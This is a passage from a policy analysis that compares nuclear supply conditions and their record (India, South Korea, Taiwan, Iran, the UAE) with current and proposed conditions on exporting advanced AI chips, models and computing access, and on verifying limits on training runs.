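Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to attempt and could explain why the second row looks bad for nuclear power. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, using three measures of an energy programme and controlling for industry, wealth, regime type, trade and security threats. In seven, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of starting a weapons programme, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine. In one model, the odds were 40% higher for countries with a reactor built or under construction, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

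These results rest on very few events. The percentages in the table imply that about 15 weapons programmes began in the whole period, about four of them in countries with a reactor built or under construction. Leaving out Iran alone reduces the raw association by about a quarter. Miller acknowledges that the tests have limited power, and they could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction. The comparison of states that acquired weapons also depends on how one classifies North Korea. If it counts as having had an energy programme, because of a reactor project that stopped after a year, the success rates become 2 of 7 and 5 of 10.

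Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, since they measured different things. Miller deliberately left out research reactors, which produced both India's and Israel's plutonium. Israel's reactor was built with French help, and the country had no nuclear power stations. Miller's study is therefore reassuring about selling power stations, but it offers little comfort about the smaller reactors and training that suppliers often treat as harmless.

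### Why might reactors make a bomb harder to get?

Miller's explanation is partly that an energy programme attracts attention. Intelligence agencies can follow its purchases and photograph its sites, and it usually brings inspectors too. The other part is that foreign governments can cut off its supplies. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type, while 31 were generating nuclear power. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

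The intelligence figures support the first part, with a qualification. They come from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries, and governments do not declassify documents at random. The assessments were also only slightly more accurate for countries with reactors (right about 37% of the time) than for the others (33%). Analysts mostly overestimated how far along the programmes were. For a supplier, overestimating is probably better than underestimating, since it leads to pressure that is too early instead of too late.

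States that want to avoid this attention can do without an energy programme. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need to buy a large reactor to have a bomb by the 1990s. North Korea had been building a reactor for two years before American intelligence noticed it. Supply conditions have little effect on a state that avoids suppliers who impose them.

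Miller concludes that policies to separate nuclear energy from weapons have largely succeeded. That is plausible, but the study compares countries with and without reactors, and most of those with reactors had accepted some conditions, so it cannot show whether stricter conditions work better than looser ones. Miller also advises the United States not to demand that partners renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because they could buy from Russia instead. This advice depends on a judgement about the market rather than on the data on new weapons programmes, which end nine years before the UAE signed its agreement.

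### The selection problem

Suppose ten states want reactors and two of them also want a bomb. A supplier asks all ten to renounce enrichment, and only the two that want a bomb refuse. Years later, one of those two has a weapon and none of the other eight does. The renunciation looks very effective, although it changed nobody's behaviour.

The UAE accepted the gold standard after deciding that it did not want to enrich, so its acceptance does little to show that the condition works. Evidence for that has to come from the few states that wanted the capability and gave it up because they needed something from the supplier.

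Selection can also hide success, because a count of the sanctions imposed leaves out the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, explains why sanctions have a poor record of stopping weapons programmes already under way. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions a credible threat. A government that depended on the United States then knew in advance that it risked sanctions, so it was less likely to start a programme. The governments that started one anyway were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions, so sanctions failed against them.

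*Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. It also reports that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. The fall in new programmes is real, but over the same years more states joined the NPT and suppliers tightened their export rules. Many of the countries that depended most on the United States also had its protection, and so had less need for a bomb.

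Miller considered similar objections to the 2017 study. One is that suppliers might have kept reactors away from the riskiest countries, which would make energy programmes look safer than they are. Miller found only one case where suppliers succeeded in doing this, Libya, which had already started a weapons programme. Countries with energy programmes were also not unusually easy to pressure, since they were less open to trade and less likely to receive American aid. But they were more likely to have nuclear-armed allies. The models control for alliances, but only with a yes-or-no measure, which is a crude way to capture how safe a government feels.

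### Getting states to sign

In *Supply to Deny* (2019), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons asks a more modest question, whether supply conditions bring states into non-proliferation agreements. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining such agreements. Gibbons uses case studies of government decisions to argue that this persuaded states to join the NPT, and that membership made any later attempt to build a bomb harder.

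The first half of this argument is easier to accept than the second. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all joined the treaty and pursued nuclear weapons while they were members. Membership did give inspectors a legal basis for finding some of that work, and it gave other governments a breach to cite.

American pressure on states to adopt the Additional Protocol had mixed success, according to Gibbons (2022) in *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*. Japan and Indonesia adopted it, but Egypt refused and still found a reactor supplier in Russia. Shaw (2022), reviewing Gibbons's book in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, summarises its explanation: American persuasion works better the more deeply a state is embedded in the American-led order. The methods range from routine messages through embassies to requests between national leaders, offers of nuclear assistance and threats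 to withhold other aid. Shaw objects that the book could have distinguished more clearly between decisions to sign agreements and decisions about weapons, which different officials usually make.

### India and the Canadian reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. The IAEA did not yet exist, so no international inspectors would visit. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes.

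On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada and the United States had warned India that they would not accept such an explosion as peaceful, but India's promise of peaceful use did not mention explosions. Current American agreements explicitly rule out explosives of any kind.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days and ended it in 1976. It did not get the CIRUS reactor back, and India kept using it until 2010. India also finished a power reactor that Canadian engineers had left half-built.

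The United States responded more slowly. Its main nuclear project in India was the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, which had two American reactors. In 1963 the United States had promised to supply all their enriched fuel for 30 years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then required states without recognised nuclear-weapon status to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities as a condition of American exports. The law applied to existing agreements after a grace period of about two years, but India refused to accept safeguards on all its facilities.

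In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license two more fuel shipments. President Jimmy Carter overrode it under the new law, which let him approve an export if refusing it would seriously damage non-proliferation aims or national security. The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by two votes. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China took over as supplier in the 1990s, and Russia's disputed 2001 fuel sale was for the same power station.

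The United States helped India find another supplier because a complete cut-off could have ended American controls on Tarapur, the one large Indian plant where it had them. Tarapur was under safeguards, and its used fuel contained a good deal of plutonium. India argued that if Washington broke its promise to supply fuel, India's own promises about inspections and reprocessing might lapse too. The requirement that safeguards outlast the agreement, now the first of the nine in American law, is meant to prevent a buyer from using this argument.

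The fuel restrictions also applied to an inspected power station that had nothing to do with the test, rather than to CIRUS, which had made the plutonium. India never accepted comprehensive safeguards, and it tested weapons again in 1998. But most suppliers refused to sell it reactors until the exemption of 2008, and this probably slowed its nuclear power programme.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan wanted nuclear weapons, or at least the means to make them, before they had nuclear power. According to Miller, both began their nuclear energy programmes in the 1970s, shortly after starting work on weapons. This order largely removes the suspicion that only states uninterested in nuclear weapons accept restraint.

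South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up the plant. The 1973 oil crisis had made nuclear power central to South Korea's economic plans. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same general type as India's. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and saw nuclear power as the solution. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled their fuel. This is unusually direct evidence that fuel dependence influenced a decision.

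The threat to the fuel supply was still only part of the pressure. The United States also threatened to withdraw its military protection and aid from both governments, and Miller writes that these threats "played a key role". Without that protection, South Korea would have faced North Korea alone, and Taiwan would have faced China alone. No one can say whether threatening the fuel supply would have been enough by itself.

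The first promises did not settle the matter, and the United States had to keep watching both South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean scientists carried out their secret plutonium experiment in 1982, several years after the government had given up the French plant. Taiwan resumed sensitive work in the 1980s, and there the United States depended on a senior nuclear scientist who was informing the CIA. The scientist left for the United States in January 1988, and American officials then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor.

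*Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), a doctoral thesis with case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, concludes that threats can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. A government that expected sanctions and went ahead has already decided to pursue the bomb despite them, so a threat gives it no new information. Taiwan and South Korea started their programmes before American laws of the late 1970s made the consequences clear, while later governments have had more reason to expect sanctions.

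Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product. Its power reactors used American heavy water, and by the early 1960s it was clear that military use would violate the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had also found that light-water reactors running on enriched American fuel would be cheaper. This fuel came with inspections, and the United States kept its price low to encourage countries to choose it. Swedish engineers therefore had a commercial interest in reactors that would make a bomb harder to build, though Sweden also had other reasons to give up the bomb.

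### Iran and the Protocol

Iran, too, was once a partner that depended on the United States. From 1957 to 1979, the United States gave Iran civil nuclear help, including a research reactor, enriched uranium fuel for the reactor, and hot cells. The 1979 revolution ended the alliance, and with it any American control over the equipment. Fuhrmann, in a commentary on the unintended consequences of nuclear exports, writes that Iran used such help for covert plutonium work between 1988 and 1992.

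Iran has applied the Additional Protocol twice without ever ratifying it:

| Period | Why Iran started | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Inspectors were investigating its undeclared nuclear work, and it was negotiating with Britain, France and Germany | The IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | The 2015 nuclear deal offered relief from sanctions | The United States had left the deal in 2018, and an Iranian law ordered an end to the extra inspections |

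Some reports give 2023 as the end of the second period, but the law took effect on 23 February 2021.

Neither period resulted from a condition of supply. Iran accepted the inspections in return for benefits that other governments could take away, and ended them when it no longer thought it was getting those benefits. Inspectors lost access just as suspicion was rising. Ratification wouldn't have got inspectors in if Iran had refused them access, but it would have made stopping the inspections a clearer breach of an obligation. That is a good reason for suppliers to insist on a protocol in force, as the United States did with the UAE.

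Russia had the most obvious nuclear leverage over Iran, because it built the Bushehr power reactor, supplies its fuel, and takes back the used fuel with the plutonium in it. But Russia did not make the Additional Protocol a condition of starting the plant, which began producing electricity in 2011, five years after Iran ended its first period of inspections under the Protocol. The sanctions that led to the 2015 deal went far beyond nuclear trade, and the United States had to persuade or coerce many other countries to join them.

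### When does a supplier have leverage?

A supplier's hold on a buyer changes as the programme develops:

| Stage | What the supplier can withhold | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | The reactor itself | South Korea, when Canada threatened to withhold reactors | Egypt, which bought from Russia |
| While the buyer needs fuel and parts | Fuel, parts and services | Taiwan, which had one fuel supplier | India, which found others |
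| While the buyer needs protection | Military support and aid | South Korea and Taiwan | Pakistan, once the United States needed its help |
| After the buyer can make its own bomb material | Trade and finance outside the nuclear field | Iran in 2015, for a few years | India and Pakistan |

A supplier that refuses before delivery loses one sale, and the buyer has no running plant to protect. That stage can last for years, as it did with China. Congress approved a nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the President had certified that China would use the goods peacefully and had reported on China's non-proliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress suspended cooperation. President Bill Clinton issued the certification in January 1998, and Kerr and Nikitin date the start of implementation to that March, almost 13 years after the agreement.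 China had joined the NPT in 1992. It had several reasons to join, but the delay gave the United States repeated chances to ask for better behaviour before anything had been shipped.

Once a buyer depends on imported fuel, both sides have more to lose from a cut-off. A country that gets half its electricity from reactors can hardly ignore a threat to their fuel. For the supplier, a cut-off ends its own sales, may break a contract and can endanger the inspections that came with the fuel. The threat is most frightening when the buyer has no other supplier available, and Taiwan was unusual in being in that position.

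The supplier must also care more about stopping the spread of weapons than about its other aims. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them for geopolitical reasons. It did not threaten France with sanctions, since France acquired the bomb before American policy hardened in the mid-1960s. South Africa's leaders, by contrast, thought sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if the country stopped making weapons, so giving up the bomb seemed unlikely to bring relief.

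American leverage based on fuel and reactors has declined since the 1970s. Early agreements assumed that the United States would supply every reactor and all the enriched uranium for small programmes such as South Korea's. The analyst Sharon Squassoni told the Senate that such a relationship was "no longer desired or possible". Energy for Growth Hub's *The Global Race for Nuclear Energy Agreements* (2025) counts 118 nuclear memoranda signed by Russia since 2005 and 104 by the United States, excluding older American 123 agreements. It classes 68 of the Russian memoranda and 21 of the American ones as "hard". These figures suggest that most buyers can now find another supplier, although a memorandum is only an early step towards a working reactor.

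Miller replies that the United States can replace nuclear leverage with other kinds. It can offer or withhold aid, military protection and access to its financial system, and can press other suppliers to stop their sales. This is true, and the sanctions on Iran are a good example, but it makes the supply condition itself less important. If a threat to a country's banks keeps it from enriching uranium, the supplier could make the same threat without ever having sold it a reactor.

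### What the law requires after a breach

The 1978 Act also made some American penalties automatic, at least on paper. The President must stop nuclear exports after a nuclear test or a serious breach of safeguards or the cooperation agreement. Exports must also stop if a state without nuclear weapons ends its safeguards agreement, or if it does work with nuclear material that has "direct significance" for making explosives and has not made enough progress towards stopping that work. The same penalty applies to any state that helps another state get a bomb, or that supplies another state with reprocessing technology outside an international arrangement to which the United States belongs. A separate rule bars nuclear exports to states that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism.

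Under each of these rules, a penalty applies only if the President determines that the conduct occurred. The President may then waive the penalty on the same grounds that Carter used in 1980. Congress has 60 days of session to object to the waiver, but the President can veto the objection. The waiver is useful in a case like Tarapur, where a strict penalty might have ended inspections, but buyers also learn from it that a friendly administration can forgive a breach.

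A supplier can also punish a partner without ending the agreement. When the United States renewed its agreement with China in 2015, officials argued that renewal would help them control the risk of China diverting technology to its military. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) attributes the decision largely to commercial pressure and writes that China went on to abuse the relationship. In 2018 the first Trump administration tightened its export policy towards China. The agreement remains in force until 2045, so the United States has sold less while keeping its legal rights over what it already supplied.

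### Has a supplier ever demanded its goods back?

There is no well-known case of the United States using its right to take back a reactor or fuel after a breach. The two standard triggers for that right are testing a nuclear device and ending a safeguards agreement, and no state without nuclear weapons seems to have done either while the right applied to it. The right may have deterred a few governments, or perhaps none of the governments it covered was ever tempted. Article 13 of the UAE's agreement adds other triggers, including enrichment, but the UAE has given the United States no reason to use them.

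When material did leave a country, the governments involved had negotiated its removal. After Taiwan closed its research reactor in 1988, the used fuel went to the United States. Vietnam cooperated in the removal of its highly enriched uranium in 2013. Both governments wanted to keep good relations with Washington, and the amount of material was small enough to ship. India put less weight on those relations, and the used American fuel at Tarapur was harder to ship, so it stayed in India.

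## What do states promise today, and what could they be asked to promise, to receive advanced AI?

Governments that receive advanced American AI chips mainly promise to keep them from unapproved users, which in practice means China above all. The UAE has also promised to invest in the United States. No published condition requires a state to forgo an AI capability, such as training its own most powerful models, so there is no current equivalent of the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium. Researchers have proposed offering states access to advanced AI in exchange for forgoing such capabilities, and the nuclear conditions suggest possible terms.

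### From groups of countries to approved companies

A government can allow foreigners access to advanced AI in three ways. It can allow the export of the chips that train and run models. It can allow the export of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which let the recipient run or alter the model without further help. Or it can let foreigners use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights.

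American export law deals mostly with chips. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began certifying foreign data centres so their American suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

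The diffusion rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. It sorted countries into three groups, placed few limits on 18 close partners, and restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule was meant to give the best American models and large clusters of chips to destinations willing to accept safety and security measures. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

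The UAE has since obtained unusually good terms. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, lets Emirati government agencies import advanced AI chips without a licence. This exemption does not cover corporations the government owns. Listed American AI companies and their Emirati subsidiaries can also import the chips without a licence, as can two Emirati companies, which the law firm Steptoe identifies as G42 and Core42. These two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again for approval. Other companies in the UAE can apply too, and BIS considers each one's ability to comply and its record.

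According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE is committed to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive American technology, and has reaffirmed a promise from a May 2025 framework to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. BIS cites the country's military partnership with the United States as a further reason for easing the controls. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) find it unclear what the United States got in return. The benefits named in the official texts are mostly money and military support, and the texts put no limit on the AI systems the UAE may build. Emirati researchers already train their own models, including the Falcon series, and no published term would stop them from training larger ones on the new chips.

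The nuclear agreement has no equivalent to the demand that G42 and Core42 become American. That change would bring the companies directly under American law, so the United States would depend less on Emirati officials to enforce the rules. In 2009 members of Congress complained that Emirati officials were doing too little to keep sensitive goods from reaching Iran. Preventing diversion is the main condition of the AI trade, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

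The US still requires a licence to export advanced chips to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for the Saudi company Humain, provided that the company met security and reporting requirements. These conditions, too, concern the chips and do not restrict what Saudi Arabia trains on them.

The American programme for exporting complete AI systems, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is mainly a sales effort. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries, and the chosen packages can receive federal finance and diplomatic help. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The order sets requirements for the companies, but receiving governments are not asked to promise restraint.

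### Computing power for rent

A Chinese company that could not import chips because of export controls could still rent them in a data centre abroad, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes this position and the rule of 19 November 2026 that narrows it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. An operator that only later starts to provide such a service also needs a licence.

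Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, those chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The threshold is therefore low enough to hinder the training of the most advanced models, unless companies can combine many smaller rentals. The rule counts linked data centres together to prevent some of this.

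BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies, because a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export control system.

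Even China can buy some advanced chips without giving anything up. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply in the United States, independent testing there, checks on customers and safeguards against remote use.

### The two models Washington withdrew

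Around 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

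The reported terms for restoring access applied to the developer, Anthropic, and placed no obligations on the foreign governments whose citizens had lost access. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, writes that Anthropic would search for security problems itself and deal with them, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News (2026)). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

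BIS removed the export control category for model weights when it rescinded the diffusion rule in November. The United States therefore has detailed rules for chips but has so far dealt with powerful models mostly one at a time.

| Current condition | Who has to meet it | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the diversion and misuse of American technology | The UAE's government | Protection of the technology |
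| Make matching investments in American AI infrastructure | The UAE's government | Political and economic alignment |
| Become American companies, or apply again | G42 and Core42 | Protection and alignment |
| Meet security and reporting requirements | Humain | Protection of the technology |
| Provide no more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies without a licence | Data centres and their suppliers | Limit on use |
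| Do not tolerate evasion of the November rule | Any government | Protection and alignment |
| Check customers and prevent unauthorised remote use | Exporters and buyers of chips for China | Protection and limit on use |
| Look for security risks and report malicious activity | Anthropic | Protection and limit on use |

None of these conditions is a restraint commitment, meaning a promise not to develop or possess a capability. The limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies is meant to hold back AI development in China, but the host country gives up only some customers. Most of the conditions apply to the supplied goods, roughly as American consent rights do in nuclear trade, so they do not cover a data centre that a state fills with Chinese chips.

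### Proposals that trade access for restraint

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. It proposes that a group of states led by the United States commit to regulating the development of the most advanced AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and coordinating to keep outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. Because the group would control the supply of advanced chips, it could offer or withhold them. The commitment to domestic regulation means that suppliers, as well as recipients, would have obligations. However, the proposal does not depend on members giving up frontier training (the training of the most capable models).

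*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all such work elsewhere and share the benefits among themselves. The moratorium resembles the enrichment ban in Article 7 of the UAE's agreement with the United States. But the United States kept its own enrichment plants under that agreement, whereas every member of the consortium would have to stop training advanced models independently. That makes the proposal fairer but also much harder to get adopted, because the countries that lead in AI would have to give up the most.

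A looser model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research group, argues in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that a joint AI project could be set up in a similar way, with the United States leading and allies owning a share. Intelsat's members could still build their own satellite systems, but under its 1971 agreement, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the organisation first, partly to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm. States that refused a ban on large training runs might accept a similar duty to consult before starting one.

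What a supplier can ask for also depends on what it shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that a leading country could share: resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and part of the money that AI earns. A supplier can't easily recover delivered chips, just as it can't take back a working reactor, but it can stop payments, and it can end access to a hosted model within hours. If a state promises restraint in exchange for chips, the supplier's leverage is therefore greatest before delivery and fades as the state learns to do without replacements. With hosted access, the supplier keeps its leverage for as long as the state finds the model useful and has no good substitute.

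### Five demands and their nuclear counterparts

| Possible demand | Nuclear counterpart | Nearest current practice |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier training outside a joint project | Renouncing enrichment | None |
| Declare all large computing sites | The Additional Protocol | Reports on some chip sales in five countries |
| Do not pass on model weights without consent | Consent to retransfer | The rescinded control on weights |
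| Use models only through a hosted service | Black-box transfer | Ordinary commercial access |
| Meet entry criteria | The 2011 criteria for sensitive technology | BIS's approval of companies in the UAE |

The first demand is the only one that would make a state forgo a capability, and it would be hard to define what is forbidden. Enrichment is a physical process, and a 20% ceiling means the same thing in every decade, but a limit on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, would need regular revision as better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. A state could also further train a model whose weights are already public, or train a new model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), at a small fraction of the original cost. A ban that didn't cover these methods would leave out much of what worries a supplier.

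Location matters less for training AI than for enrichment. Article 7 forbids certain plants on Emirati territory, but a ministry in Abu Dhabi could train a model on chips in Norway. An AI version of the article would therefore have to cover what the government and its companies do anywhere. It would also need a rule for private firms with foreign owners.

A more basic difficulty is that the same chips can train models and run them. A state can use nuclear power without an enrichment plant, but to use AI on a large scale without its own large data centres, it would have to rely on someone else's. Finding an enrichment plant in the UAE would prove a breach, but finding a data centre would not if the agreement let the recipient have one for running models. The parties could partly solve this problem by limiting how many chips a state may connect in one cluster, and the November rule's treatment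 of linked data centres is a useful start on defining a cluster. They would still face the question of whether anyone could reliably check such a limit.

The second demand, a declaration of all large computing sites, would show the supplier where large-scale computing takes place across the whole country. A useful declaration would include each site's location, owner, power supply, number and type of chips, and largest customers. It would have to cover chips from every source, because a declaration limited to American chips would have the same weakness as the US-Saudi safeguards agreement.

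Governments often know less about private data centres than about nuclear plants. Under the Additional Protocol, states need only make "every reasonable effort" to report certain private research. That standard would be too weak for AI, because private companies own most of the computing power. A recipient state would probably need to pass a law requiring data-centre operators to register. Cloud companies would object to naming their customers, but they could give the names to an inspectorate in confidence, much as centrifuge manufacturers can protect their designs through managed access.

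The third demand is familiar from nuclear trade, but model weights are much harder to control than reactor fuel. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A right of return would be nearly useless, since the recipient could send back the file and keep a copy.

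Nuclear agreements also cover material made with supplied goods. The AI counterpart would be a model that the recipient trained on the supplied model's answers. Unless an agreement covered such models, a state could keep its promise not to pass on the weights and still share most of the supplied model's capabilities by passing on its own model.

For these reasons, a cautious supplier would prefer the fourth demand and keep the weights. With a hosted service, as with a black-box enrichment plant, the recipient gets the product without learning how to copy the machine. The supplier can run the service at home, or in the recipient's country on sealed equipment with the supplier's own staff. Running it at home is safer for the supplier, but a government that wants to use AI on tax files, medical records or military plans will dislike sending them abroad and may insist on a local installation.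 The host could then seize the installation after a quarrel, as it could with an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

Low-enriched uranium reveals little about how to build a centrifuge, but a large enough collection of a hosted model's answers can help train an imitation. The supplier would need to limit this use by contract and monitor traffic for it.

The fifth demand would determine which states may receive the other goods. Based on the 2011 list, a state would need a clean record under earlier technology agreements, working export controls on chips and weights, an agreement with the supplier on forbidden uses, adequate protection against theft, and rules for the safe use of AI at home. BIS already examines the compliance records of individual companies in the UAE. A state-level test would also examine whether the government can enforce its own laws, and on that point Saudi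 Arabia would currently fail the nuclear criteria. Unlike the 2011 text, an AI list should also require the supplier to consider the buyer's need, especially why a state wants weights or a very large cluster when a hosted service would be enough.

### What would a recipient want in return?

Assured supply would come first. The June 2026 ban cut off customers around the world from Fable 5 almost overnight, although they had done nothing to cause it. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the talks that followed as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign ministry could reasonably wonder whether its country would keep access if its own interests differed. The UAE faces a milder form of the same problem, since its two companies' chip approvals expire within nine months of the rule that granted them.

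An interruption in AI supply could also do harm sooner than one in nuclear fuel supply. A reactor runs for a year or more on one load of fuel, and a state can store the next load, but it cannot stockpile a hosted AI service. A recipient could ask for a minimum notice period, a short list of permitted reasons for suspension, and continued access for hospitals and other essential services during a dispute. It might also ask the supplier to leave an encrypted copy of the model with a neutral body, which would release it if the supplier cut off access for reasons unrelated to a breach. This would be roughly equivalent to the IAEA's fuel bank. The supplier would have to trust the neutral body with the weights and would lose some of its ability to threaten a cut-off, so it would probably agree only for older models.

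If the UAE gave up frontier training, it would also want a stronger guarantee of equal terms than the duty to consult in its nuclear agreement. Otherwise, Saudi Arabia could refuse to make the same promise and still get the chips. A clause that automatically released the UAE from its promise if another state got easier terms would be fair to the UAE, but one lenient deal could then undo several strict ones. A better clause might improve the UAE's access while leaving its promise in place.

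A state joining a joint project would also want some control over it, including votes, places for its researchers and a share of the income. The supplier could promise not to use its veto for commercial advantage, as the United States promised the UAE on nuclear consents. This promise would matter a good deal in AI, because the company that hosts a state's public services could use a refusal of consent to keep out competitors.

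### Would this fix a hierarchy of AI powers?

A state that promises not to train frontier models accepts that other states will. The countries that lead when the agreement is signed would keep the skills and the machines, and everyone else would depend on those countries. The NPT created a similar division between five states and the rest, and many governments still resent it. Nearly every other nuclear supplier rejected President Bush's 2004 proposal on enrichment because it would have created another such division. The diffusion rule met comparable resistance, even though it required much less of other countries than a promise not to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster writes that the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

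Supporters of a trade can answer that the hierarchy exists anyway. Most governments cannot gather the money, chips and specialists needed to train a frontier model, so they would lose little by promising not to, while good access to the best models could help their schools, clinics and businesses now. This is a fair point about Jordan or Ghana, but it is much weaker for France, Japan or South Korea, which could plausibly build frontier models if they chose to. As with enrichment, the states that would lose least by making the promise are those whose restraint matters least.

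The reply also understates how dependent the recipients would become. Enriched uranium is the same product whether it comes from Russia or Urenco, but a model reflects its developer's decisions about what to refuse, how to describe a disputed border and whose law to follow. A government that runs its offices on the model adopts those decisions too. Countries that dislike this can turn to Chinese developers, several of which publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. A supplier that asks for too much may therefore lose the customer without getting the promise, as the United States did with Jordan.

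Open criteria, like those France proposed for enrichment technology, would soften the objection, but criteria for *receiving* AI do not give a state a way to become an equal. To do that, the agreement would need to let members take part in the joint project's research and decisions as they met further conditions.

The objection is much weaker if the leading countries accept the same restraint, as the consortium proposal requires. They would still have a head start in skills and equipment, but they could not use it to train rival models on their own. The United States has shown no sign of offering this. In a more modest arrangement, recipients would forgo frontier training for perhaps three to five years, and the promise would lapse unless they renewed it. The UAE's enrichment ban can outlast a 30-year agreement, which is tolerable because nuclear technology changes slowly, but few governments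 could sensibly judge what they would be giving up in AI over the same period.

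## Which promises of restraint about AI could be verified?

Inspectors could already check much of a state's declaration of its large computing sites, because big sites are hard to hide and a few companies make nearly all the chips. Within a few years, they could also check a limit on training at sites they can enter, if sensors that work on single chips also work on whole data centres. Once a state has a model's weights, its promise not to pass them on rests mostly on trust. A state that uses a model through a hosted service needs the least inspection because the supplier runs the model, but nobody can confirm that the state uses no other model.

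### How large is a forbidden training run?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) or more. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly an H100 at 40% of its top 16-bit speed, performs in 90 days

4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, they draw 45 megawatts.

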